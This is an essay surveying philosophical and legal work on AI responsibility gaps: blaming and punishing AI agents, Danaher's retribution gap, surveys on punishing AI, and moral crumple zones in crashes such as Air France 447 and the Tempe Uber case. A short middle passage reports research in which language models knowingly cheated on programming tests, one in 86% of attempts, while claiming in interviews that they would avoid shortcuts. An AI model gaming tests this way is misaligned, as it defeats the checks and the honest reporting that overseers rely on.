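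Altehenger and Menges also argue that a moral conversation does not need the wrongdoer to take part. People discuss the crimes of American slaveholders, who are dead, because doing so helps them recognise and avoid similar wrongs. They could likewise discuss a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. This seems right, but people would soon ask who chose the car's priorities or failed to check them. The manufacturer, unlike the slaveholders, can still explain itself, so there is less reason to hold the conversation without it.

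### Protest and signalling

Protesting against a wrong puts on record that it was not acceptable. The philosopher Matt Talbert thinks this is mainly for the protester and fellow sufferers, so it has a point even if it will never change the wrongdoer's mind. People can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it. Altehenger and Menges conclude that pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that risks their lives to save time, even if the car can't understand them.

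Protest against a language-model agent works today because it requires nothing of the agent, only someone who objects and, usually, someone who listens. But this also means that protest gives us little reason to target the agent in particular. The supplier probably objects that nobody phoned him before changing his bank details, and the company decided how to handle such changes. If the agent confuses two similar names despite everyone's care, protesting against the company would be unfair. Protesting against the agent may also be misplaced, because protest implies that someone did wrong, and an innocent mix-up may not be a wrong.

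Blame also shows other people which norms the blamer accepts. The philosophers David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas point out that this signal can reach many people at once. Someone who objects to a racist joke at work shows the person who told it, the bystanders and the colleague it insulted that she finds it unacceptable. Because such reactions are often quick and hard to fake, they give others fairly reliable information about her. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first, and think many of us would want to show the other customers that we were on their side.

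A language-model agent could do something similar by posting a demeaning summary of a colleague's work in a company's group chat. If the others object immediately, the colleague knows they support her. The agent is a natural target because everyone has just seen its message and its developer is not in the conversation. This may be the best case for blaming an AI agent directly. Even so, the others could show the same support by telling her the summary was unfair and asking the manager to change the agent's instructions. That might be the stronger signal, because people risk nothing by telling off a machine and so reveal little about themselves when they do it.

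### Managing relationships

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that blaming someone means recognising that he has damaged a relationship and adjusting one's attitudes towards him. Altehenger and Menges do not accept this as a definition of blame, but they agree that blame can do this. Their example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, whose duties include planning the household staff's work. If he did this carelessly, his employer might give the job to someone else. If an AI system had the job and began neglecting it to search for bargains online, its users would have a similar reason to stop relying on it.

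The other party does not have to be human. People withdraw their trust from a ferry company after an accident, and they may spend less time with a pet that hurts them. On Scanlon's view, the other party must make decisions and regularly meet the standards of the relationship, not just by chance. Altehenger and Menges think some AI systems meet these conditions.

For the invoice agent, this would mean that the company removes some of its permissions and the clerk checks its work more closely. This function depends more than the others on blaming the agent itself. The clerk can't work out which payments to check by thinking less of the developer, but she can if she knows that this agent confuses similar names. Her knowledge may go out of date quickly, though, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent without renaming the product. The supplier, by contrast, deals with the company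 and has no relationship with its agent. He can protect himself by asking the company to pay in advance.

People can rely less on something without blaming it, as when they stop using a faulty thermometer. Unlike a thermometer, an AI agent makes decisions, but an engineer who took the design stance, treating the agent as a designed system, would remove the same permissions as someone who blamed it, and for the same reason. Blame adds disapproval, and whether that is appropriate depends on what the agent is like.

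### Blameworthy in the attributability sense

Blaming something may be useful even if it is not blameworthy. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some AI systems are blameworthy in the attributability sense. On this view, what a system did can reveal something bad about it, which makes it fitting to judge it badly and disapprove. This kind of blame need not involve anger, and it does not imply that the system deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

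One example compares two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. On a dark, narrow lane he finds a man lying in the road. He can't drive round him, and turning back would cause a long delay. His passengers are not looking and nobody else is there, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same. If Travis's behaviour shows that he is ruthless, it is hard to see why Tesber's behaviour does not show that Tesber is ruthless too.

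Altehenger and colleagues defend the comparison with an account by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, an agent is blameworthy for an act if it is explained by an intrinsic desire (a desire for something for its own sake) for something bad, or by the lack of one for something good. So Tesber is blameworthy if it can have intrinsic desires, lacks an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, and runs the man over because it lacks that desire.

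Whether Tesber can have desires depends on what a desire is. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring profit. On another, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and most defenders of this theory accept that designers can give a state its function. On a third, which Arpaly and Schroeder accept, to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, as Tesber does if it learns by reinforcement. The answer is uncertain only on the theory that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, because nobody knows which physical systems can have feelings.

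The reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder prefer, is harder to apply to language-model agents. Developers use rewards to train the underlying model, but it usually stops learning before anyone uses the agent. The agent in use may therefore have no working reward system, and so no desires on this theory. It would still have desires on the first two theories.

The lack of a desire explains an act only if the agent could realistically have had that desire. Similarly, a drought can explain why crops failed, but the fact that aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth cannot, even if that would have saved the crops. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber meets this condition because its designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people. Toddlers and dogs do not meet it because biology prevents them from acquiring such a sophisticated desire, so they are not blameworthy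 on this account.

But if the designers could easily have given Tesber this desire, they are probably to blame for not doing so. Altehenger and colleagues accept that designers and users may be blameworthy too. The account therefore fills a culpability gap only if the system could realistically have had better priorities and nobody was careless in not providing them. This might happen with a language model if its developer trained and tested it carefully but missed a bad priority that appears only in unusual circumstances.

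Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that engineers give a robot its character, so it is like a person manipulated into doing wrong. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a man made ruthless by evil neuroscientists is still ruthless, although it may be unfair to punish him. This is a good reply for the kind of blame they have in mind, which depends only on what the agent is like. But that kind of blame is modest, since it is close to reporting that the system has bad priorities and acts on them.

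In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) sets a higher standard for responsibility, which requires agents to make commitments and treat them as their own. He argues that a language model only turns inputs into probabilities, and that picking a word at random from those probabilities is not a choice. He also thinks a model's outputs are about things only in a sense derived from people. Altehenger and colleagues can accept that Tesber makes no commitments, because their account requires only desires, but they can't accept that it lacks real desires, so they still partly disagree with Keshet. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that accountability cannot pass to machines. Someone could accept this and still think Tesber ruthless, because a trait can be attributable to Tesber without making it answerable or open to sanctions.

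The account is difficult to apply to real behaviour, as the cheating models show. The models usually noted in their reasoning that a test contradicted the specification, so most of the cheating was not an innocent mistake. Yet a single sentence about priorities stopped it, which suggests that the models had treated passing the tests as what the researchers wanted most. Clarifying Travis's instructions would not have led him to spare the man. Ozer and Nti do not claim that the models are offenders.

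In the invoice case, if the agent simply mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one, its behaviour shows no bad priority. It might show one if the agent noticed the new account number, recognised it as a warning sign and paid anyway to clear the day's invoices on time.

### List's requirement of moral agency

List thinks an AI system with bad priorities can bear responsibility only if it also meets his conditions of moral judgment, information and control. His model is the corporation. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this gap. He proposes that society let powerful organisations operate in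 high-stakes settings only if they have structures, such as ethics committees, for judging and correcting their own conduct.

List similarly proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can bear responsibility for what they do, or if legal representatives take it on for them. To build such a system, developers could write moral rules into it or train it on many examples of good decisions. Rules make it easier to verify in advance that the system will comply, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Training may come closer to human judgment, but it makes compliance harder to verify. List also discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box". Like a flight recorder, it would record a system's internal states so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident.

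In 2021, List thought that existing systems did not yet meet his conditions. Control may be the easiest for today's agents to meet. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system's freedom depends on whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as an agent that makes choices and controls what it does, and that it need not be unpredictable or have some mysterious property. Moral agency is harder to establish. A language model can give a moral judgment on almost any case, but List also requires it to act on its judgments. When Ozer and Nti described workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked what it would do, it never chose the shortcut, but it cheated in 86% of its attempts at the programming tasks. A regulator applying List's test would therefore have to watch what a system does as well as ask it about right and wrong.

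*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI systems to be capable of moral reasoning is too demanding. Doctors make many diagnostic errors, so a medical system that made fewer would be worth having even if it could not reason about morality. Regulators could monitor its results and withdraw it if it became dangerous. This objection is strong when a system does one task and people can count its mistakes. It is weaker for an agent with wide discretion, which will face choices that no accuracy test has covered. In either case, the outcome depends mostly on people, because developers must build the system and regulators must decide whether it qualifies.

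### Which gaps blame can fill

An AI agent that met List's conditions could fill a culpability gap. Attributability-blameworthiness fills less of it. It lets us disapprove of an agent whose bad priorities caused a harm when no human was careless, but it still leaves no one who deserves a penalty. It also doesn't help the supplier whose payment the agent misdirected because two names looked alike. That agent meant to pay the right supplier, so its mistake gives us nothing to disapprove of.

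Conversation with an AI system can narrow the moral accountability gap. A doctor who can't explain an AI diagnosis could at least pass on the system's own explanation. She would still need other evidence that it accurately described how the system reached the diagnosis, and would have to explain why she trusted the system.

Explanations from the agent do less for public accountability. Even if a city council's agent could explain perfectly why it paid an invoice, voters would still not know why the council chose the agent, what councillors knew about its errors or why they let it spend public money. Protest might push the council to answer these questions, but only if people directed it at the council.

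An active responsibility gap exists before any harm happens, so blame comes too late to prevent the first harm. Blaming the agent may lead the company to appoint someone to confirm new account numbers, but no one would learn from the blame alone that the job is theirs. List's proposal comes closer to filling this gap, because a developer or deployer who wanted a licence would have to show in advance how the system met List's conditions or who would take responsibility for it.

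None of these functions compensates the victim. Altehenger and colleagues say their view creates a need for compensation schemes and strong incentives for safety. List suggests that a responsible AI system might have to be backed by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that unless AI systems become legal persons, their corporate developers would most likely hold the money, which is ordinary corporate responsibility. It suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would pay injured patients without blaming anyone. Most people probably distinguish blame from payment too. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

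## The retribution gap and the wish to punish

Even when compensation covers a victim's whole loss, people may still want someone to be punished. Suppose a hospital's AI agent changes a prescription and the patient dies. An insurer pays his widow, but she also wants a court to punish whoever killed him. If the developer, the hospital and the nurse on duty all took proper care, none of them deserves the punishment she wants.

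### Danaher's argument

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argued that cases like this would become more common. Retribution means harming someone because he deserves it, in proportion to the wrong he did. Danaher wrote about robots, but his argument depends on how much a machine does without human direction, so it also applies to AI agents without bodies.

1. When something causes serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
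2. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will increasingly want to punish robots, or the people who made them.
4. Robots do not deserve punishment, and often their makers don't either.
5. When people want to punish someone for a harm and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open retribution gaps.

Danaher's evidence for the first step is psychological. People readily attribute events to an agent when no agent caused them. Every human society punishes, and people in experiments will give up something of their own to punish those who break a group's norms. They base penalties mostly on how blameworthy the offender was, even when they say they care about deterrence. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, call this evidence mixed, because other psychologists have found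 that punishment often serves social ends. People's motives for punishing affect the size of the gap, since a safer system might satisfy the widow if she mainly wants to protect other patients, but will not if she wants retribution.

The second step can hold even if robots make the world safer. Suppose reckless drivers cause 600 of a country's 1,000 road deaths each year, and the other 400 have no culprit. If self-driving cars halve the total but none of the remaining 500 deaths has a culprit, the number of deaths without a culprit rises from 400 to 500.

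In the fourth step, Danaher says that people deserve punishment only if they intended the harm, were reckless about it or were grossly negligent. Ordinary negligence is not enough, so the retribution gap is wider than the culpability gap that Matthias described. The managers who let software change suppliers' account numbers unchecked were careless and deserve blame, but by Danaher's standard they may not deserve punishment.

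Danaher doubted that robots have the mental states needed to deserve punishment, or any sensitivity to moral reasons. He thought their makers often don't deserve it either, for much the same reasons that Matthias gave and because large teams divide any remaining blame. He rejected the objection that releasing a highly autonomous machine is reckless in itself, because we don't treat the makers of other useful devices as reckless for releasing them, and because it would be unfair to punish people for what they could not reasonably expect. This argument does not apply to a developer whose own tests revealed the dangerous behaviour before release. Danaher allowed for such cases, claiming only that deserving humans become harder to find as machines become more autonomous.

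A retributivist could object that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve, so nothing has gone wrong. Danaher accepted this. His retribution gap is the mismatch between people's wish to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it, and he worried about what people would do to close it.

### What the gap could lead to

One danger is that people punish the wrong party. Courts might stretch the idea of gross negligence until it covers careful engineers. Companies might also design machines to draw blame away from the company. In studies that Danaher cites, people held a robot less responsible if it explained what it was doing or if it looked less human, though neither has much to do with what a robot deserves.

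Danaher also considered making a company's senior managers answer for its robots the way military commanders answer for their troops. Announcing this rule in advance would make managers more careful and make punishing them fairer. But people who do not deserve punishment could still receive it. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' war crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher added that such a strict rule might slow the development of machines that save lives, and that a loose network of programmers has no one in a commander's position.

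People may also lose trust in courts that repeatedly find no one to punish, and turn to vigilantism. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, describes a possible example. In 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Afterwards, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, although the vans belonged to Waymo, a company that had no part in Herzberg's death. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure the attackers wanted retribution.

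The last consequence might be welcome. If people repeatedly find no one who deserves retribution, they may become more willing to listen to those who want the law to reduce harm instead.

### Surveys on punishing AI

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 3,315 Americans about an offence in medicine or war. Each participant judged an AI program, a robot or a human that had acted either alone or under supervision. On a scale from 0 to 3, the machines averaged 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for punishment, while humans who did the same things averaged 2.34 and 2.41. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, rating their awareness at 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans.

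Before reading about the offence, participants assigned to judge a machine also rated whether punishing one would work, on a scale from −2 to 2. They mostly doubted that punishment would serve as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from offending again (−0.75), but they tended to think that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages. They also opposed giving machines physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues treat as a precondition for criminal punishment. A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

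Lima and colleagues' own figures are evidence against their suggestion that participants may have wanted to reform the machines. Participants who thought a machine could learn were no more eager to punish it than the others (a correlation of −0.02), whereas those who expected punishment to deter it or to serve as retribution were more eager (0.34 and 0.28). Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. The standard deviation for punishment was 1.28, and on this scale it cannot go much above 1.5, so answers must have clustered towards the two ends. Many participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all.

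Sparrow had assumed that people would balk at holding a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen tested this with his case of the surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after checking for attention and native language: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In their version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI system that could make its own decisions for others.

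Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the AI's average responsibility rating was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. In all three countries, participants held the general more responsible when he had sent an AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average rating for pilot and general together was nearly the same in both versions.

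Kneer and Christen take these results to support Danaher, since people who shared Sparrow's reasoning would have held nobody responsible. This conclusion is premature because they asked participants about responsibility but not punishment, and people can blame someone without wanting him to suffer. Participants who blamed the general may also have been right, if he was reckless to send such an aircraft.

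Kneer and Christen offer two explanations of why people blame the AI. People may really believe that it had bad intentions. Or they may take the intentional stance too far, using it to make sense of a machine and then blaming the machine without really thinking that it has intentions. An experiment in *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) favours the first explanation. Participants agreed that a robot literally knew it would cause harm and denied that they were speaking metaphorically.

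Ungless and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, law and robotics and found very little that measured the wish to punish AI separately from the wish to blame it. One study of a self-driving car accident measured blame by asking whether the engineer should be "punished" and whether the car should be "destroyed", as if these were equivalent. The survey by Lima and colleagues also predates the widespread use of language models, so attitudes may have changed since.

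### Would punishing the AI close the gap?

If some AI agents can be blamed, a court might punish the agent itself. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed adapting human penalties to AI, as the law has already done for companies. As Ungless and colleagues describe his proposals, deletion would replace the death penalty, and work for the public good would replace fines or community service.

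Punishment can make someone suffer, satisfy the public and do justice, and it can do any of these without the others. A mob that hangs an innocent man makes him suffer and may feel satisfied, but it has not done justice. Punishing an AI agent would close the retribution gap only if it satisfied people by giving the agent what it deserves.

Sparrow ruled out punishing machines on the grounds that they cannot suffer. Danaher's definition of retribution is a little wider, because it also counts setbacks to the offender's interests. An AI agent has goals in List's sense, so perhaps deleting it harms it by preventing it from achieving them. But frustrating a goal can probably count as punishment only if the goal matters to the agent. A chess program fails to achieve its goal whenever it loses a game, and nobody thinks losing harms it. We cannot determine whether a goal matters to an agent by taking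 the intentional stance toward it.

Punishing an AI might satisfy people even if it feels nothing. In an experiment that Ungless and colleagues report, participants gave up some of their own money to reduce the reward of a computer that had divided a fund unfairly, though they recognised afterwards that money meant nothing to the computer. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan thinks that victims may need to see the robot itself punished, because they cannot simply choose to be satisfied by someone else's punishment. But this satisfaction may not last once people reflect on it, since most participants in the survey by Lima and colleagues doubted that punishing a machine would serve as retribution. Danaher compares punishing a machine to the scene in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which the hotel owner Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. A court that punished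 a machine to make the widow feel better would be tricking her into thinking that it had found someone who deserved to suffer.

For the punishment to be just, the court would have to punish the right system. The hospital's agent consists of an underlying model, which the developer may run for thousands of customers, and the hospital's own instructions, stored notes and permissions. If the court deletes only the hospital's part, the hospital can set up much the same agent again within days, but if the court deletes the model, every customer loses a system that may have served them well. People also may not see deletion as a penalty. Ungless and colleagues cite research in which people did not regard switching off a machine as inherently harmful to it, and Lima and colleagues suspect that "killing" software would express condemnation less well than destroying a robot.

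A court could instead shut the agent down for a year, as it might send a person to prison. The agent would not experience the year, but nurses would have to do its work and patients might wait longer for their medicine. Suspending a dangerous agent is sensible while engineers look for the fault, just as airlines ground a type of aircraft after a crash. That precaution should end once the engineers have fixed the fault, but a one-year punishment would have to continue until the year was over.

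Retraining helps future patients most, because it may remove the fault. The developer pays for it, and would have the same reason to retrain a faulty model that nobody blamed. Retraining also fits poorly with retribution, since a successfully retrained system no longer has the priorities people wanted to punish it for. Lima and colleagues add that reprogramming a machine does not teach anyone else that what it did was wrong. Sentencing an agent to work for the public good has a similar problem, because somebody has to pay for its computing power, so the sentence amounts to a donation by its owner.

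All of these penalties fall on people or companies. A court could punish them directly if they were at fault, and match the penalty to their fault rather than to the agent's value to them. If they were not at fault, the court harms innocent people to punish something that probably feels nothing. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch accept that punishing AI could express condemnation and discourage others from building similar systems, but they conclude that the drawbacks would be too great. They would rather have the law name a person in advance who faces liability for an AI's crimes, though that person may not deserve punishment.

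The case for punishing an AI agent would be stronger if the agent cared about its own future and met List's conditions for responsibility. Losing its memory or its freedom to act might then be bad for the agent itself, and the penalty could be just. But the penalty would close the retribution gap only if the agent deserved it, and an agent that killed the patient through an innocent mistake would not deserve it.

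### Leaving the gap open

Kraaijeveld thinks that people should control their wish for retribution instead of looking for ways to satisfy it. He relies on an evolutionary argument by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger makes punishment seem worthwhile in itself, but humans probably evolved anger because it had benefits, such as deterring cheats. We would therefore feel this way whether or not punishment was worthwhile in itself, so the feeling is not evidence that it is.

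This argument may prove too much. Evolution also explains why parents feel that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and few parents would doubt that obligation for that reason. Kraaijeveld also accepts that retribution might be justified on other grounds. But his practical conclusion requires only a much weaker premise. Retributivists should agree that where nobody deserves punishment, it would be wrong to punish anyone, however strongly people want it.

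To control the wish to punish, Kraaijeveld recommends a technique that psychologists have proposed for unconscious racial bias. A person rehearses the plan that if she learns a robot has caused harm and cannot identify anyone to blame, she will think that retribution is not the right response. He gives no evidence that this works on anger at machines. The plan also depends on knowing that nobody is to blame. The widow cannot know this until someone has investigated, and a hospital with something to hide would benefit if her anger were dismissed as bias. Kneer and Christen similarly warn that if people get used to the gap, they may stop wanting to punish those who do deserve it.

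Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet, as when two patients need the only ventilator. People may tell themselves that the choice was easy, pass it to someone else, or make it and accept the responsibility. A doctor who has to choose may carry that burden for years, so Danaher sees leaving some of these gaps open as an advantage of using machines. However, somebody still has to decide what will count in a patient's favour when the machine chooses. The argument also does not cover the fatal prescription, which was a mistake rather than a tragic choice. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* defends accepting the responsibility instead, including when the choice is hard because the facts are uncertain,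 as may be true for a radiologist who defers to an AI system.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, questions whether blame is worth protecting. She cites psychological research suggesting that blame can weaken people's motivation to behave well and make it harder for them to reform. It can also teach them to avoid being blamed rather than to avoid causing harm, like a driver who keeps to the speed limit only when the police are watching. It falls hardest on people with the fewest means to make amends, who are then blamed further for failing to do so.

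Her main examples of an alternative come from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In its early years, Toyota fired workers who made mistakes, so workers hid their mistakes and cars left the factory with several defects. Toyota later began treating each reported problem as a sign of a fault in the system, and its cars improved greatly. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change. The end of blame may not explain all of Toyota's improvement, because the company also began to draw on its workers' expertise. Still, the examples suggest that the hospital should let nurses report the agent's errors without fear, since it would then be more likely to learn about the next wrong dose before a patient takes it.

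This approach works less well when the people in charge do not want to find the fault. A developer that hides a known defect to protect its sales is unlikely to report the defect just because nobody will blame it. Gogoshin rejects retribution, but she agrees that someone who does grave and malicious harm should not get away with it. She cites Peter Königs, who thinks that penalties designed to prevent further harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice without appealing to desert. If Mulligan is right about victims, such penalties might not satisfy the widow. Lima and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help settle this by testing whether people are less eager to punish an AI once its manufacturer has been punished.

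## Scapegoats and moral crumple zones

Even when a human is culpable for harm an AI agent causes, people may blame someone else or the agent itself. In the forged invoice case, the company's careless managers could escape blame by pointing to the clerk who approved the payment or the agent that prepared it. The developer could point out that it had told customers to check the agent's work. Or the developer, the managers and the clerk could each accept so little of the blame that none of them has to change anything.

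If the blame falls on the clerk, she becomes a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. An AI scapegoat is the reverse, because the machine takes blame that people or companies deserve. The company may benefit either way, but the clerk suffers if people blame her and may be relieved if they blame the agent.

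### Disclaimers and diluted blame

Companies can move blame onto users by warning them. ChatGPT carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". The companion app Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice", and Character.ai reminds users that they are not talking to a real person. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that such notices make users responsible for risks that the companies built into their products. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. But they accept that courts are right to penalise lawyers who cite cases an AI invented.

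Whether a warning shifts blame unfairly depends largely on whether the person who gets it can act on it. A lawyer can look up a court decision before citing it, but the invoice clerk doesn't have time to phone every supplier whose details have changed. A notice telling her to check carefully would make her look careless without making the payments much safer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar tactic as treating "the human user as scapegoat". A company says someone misused its product when its own interface or instructions were unclear or misleading. The paper gives accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

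Blame can also spread so thinly that it has no effect. A company may build an agent using a model that another firm trained for general use and software from a third. If the agent causes harm, each firm can say the fault lay in someone else's part. Cooper and colleagues think engineers could often trace such harms, though with difficulty. Even when the cause is known, each party may get too little blame if people simply split it between a developer that hid a weakness and managers who ignored an obvious risk.

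### The computer as scapegoat

In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable, and companies' practice of owning software while denying liability for it. Nissenbaum revisited the four barriers with Cooper and other researchers in 2022.

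According to Nissenbaum, as Cooper and colleagues present her argument, people blame computers because computers now do jobs that people in positions of responsibility used to do. If a bank manager wrongly refused a loan, the customer knew whom to blame, and a program that takes over the manager's job can take over the blame as well. Once people have one explanation for a harm, Nissenbaum wrote, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps to cause the death but intends nothing. Even some people who know how computers work blame them. When Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science students, 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors.

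Nissenbaum's claim about explanations doesn't depend on the comparison with a bullet, which people who think AI agents can be blameworthy will reject. A getaway driver may be guilty of his part in a robbery and still take blame that belongs to the person who planned it. An AI agent could likewise deserve some blame for a harm and be a scapegoat for the rest. So even if an agent is blameworthy, blaming it may still do harm. Whether blaming a machine makes people blame humans less remains an empirical question.

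A company can also use a machine as a scapegoat without treating it as an agent. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy, as its engineers promised. When it misses a patient's tumour, the engineers can say that it is working as expected. This makes the error seem like a property of the system, although people chose to accept that error rate. Their real example is Northpointe, whose software estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. When critics showed that the software was biased, Northpointe replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to one by which its software showed no bias.

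Engineers can also attribute errors to chance. Training a model on the same data in a different order can change how well it detects tumours, so a missed tumour may seem like bad luck. These excuses rely on the design stance, so giving up the intentional stance would not stop companies from using their machines to avoid blame.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Elish uses the crash as one of her main examples of a moral crumple zone. Computers on an Airbus carry out the pilots' commands, and in normal conditions they override any command that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls, or loses lift, when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

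About an hour and a half into the flight, ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot could not work without this measurement, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the usual protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the plane stalled. The correct response to a stall is to push the nose down, and the crew had enough height and time to do it.

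The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and later 41. The computer rejected this last reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. For a time the two junior pilots moved their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

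French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the pilots' responses, their training and the way the plane's systems gave them information. American news outlets put the pilots in their headlines. Airbus knew the tubes could freeze and had begun replacing them, though this plane still had the old ones. One typical report mentioned Airbus's knowledge and the replacements only in its second half.

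Elish argues that the system gave the pilots more responsibility than control, though she does not claim that they did nothing wrong. Two of the three had flown mainly Airbuses, in which pilots spend more time watching the computers than flying, and research shows that people's skills fade when automation takes over. Regulators nevertheless treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. This part of the argument is stronger than the evidence from headlines, because Elish picked a few reports and did not sample the coverage systematically.

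A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the judges found that both companies had been imprudent but saw no certain causal link with the crash. In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies, held them solely responsible and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", Airways reports, because the companies could have dealt sooner with the freezing tubes and the pilots' poor training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

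The first court's reasoning suggests one way an operator's mistake can protect a company. The mistake comes last, so it can seem to break the link between earlier carelessness and the harm. The appeals court's verdict means blame need not stay with the operator, but it came 17 years after the crash.

### When operators take the blame

Elish found a similar pattern after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because their instruments suggested there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

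Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. After a certain sequence of rapid commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. A *New York Times* headline referred to a "Computer Mistake", and patients and families sued the manufacturer. According to Elish, the technicians escaped blame because they could not have known that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain, and because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

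The Therac-25 case also shows that blaming a computer does not always protect the company that made it. People treated the machine as a faulty product, so they traced its errors to the manufacturer. A company is safer from blame if people treat its machine as a separate party with a will of its own.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the automated system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until just before the impact, and police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that "the Uber would likely not be at fault" and that police might seek charges against the driver.

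Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators described failures in the software, which did not recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo that could brake automatically, but Uber's software disabled this feature while it was controlling the car. With the feature on, the car would probably have stopped in time. Elish adds that people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and then taking over suddenly. Google could not reasonably solve this problem, so it dropped its plans for cars that would hand control to a human in difficult moments.

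Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

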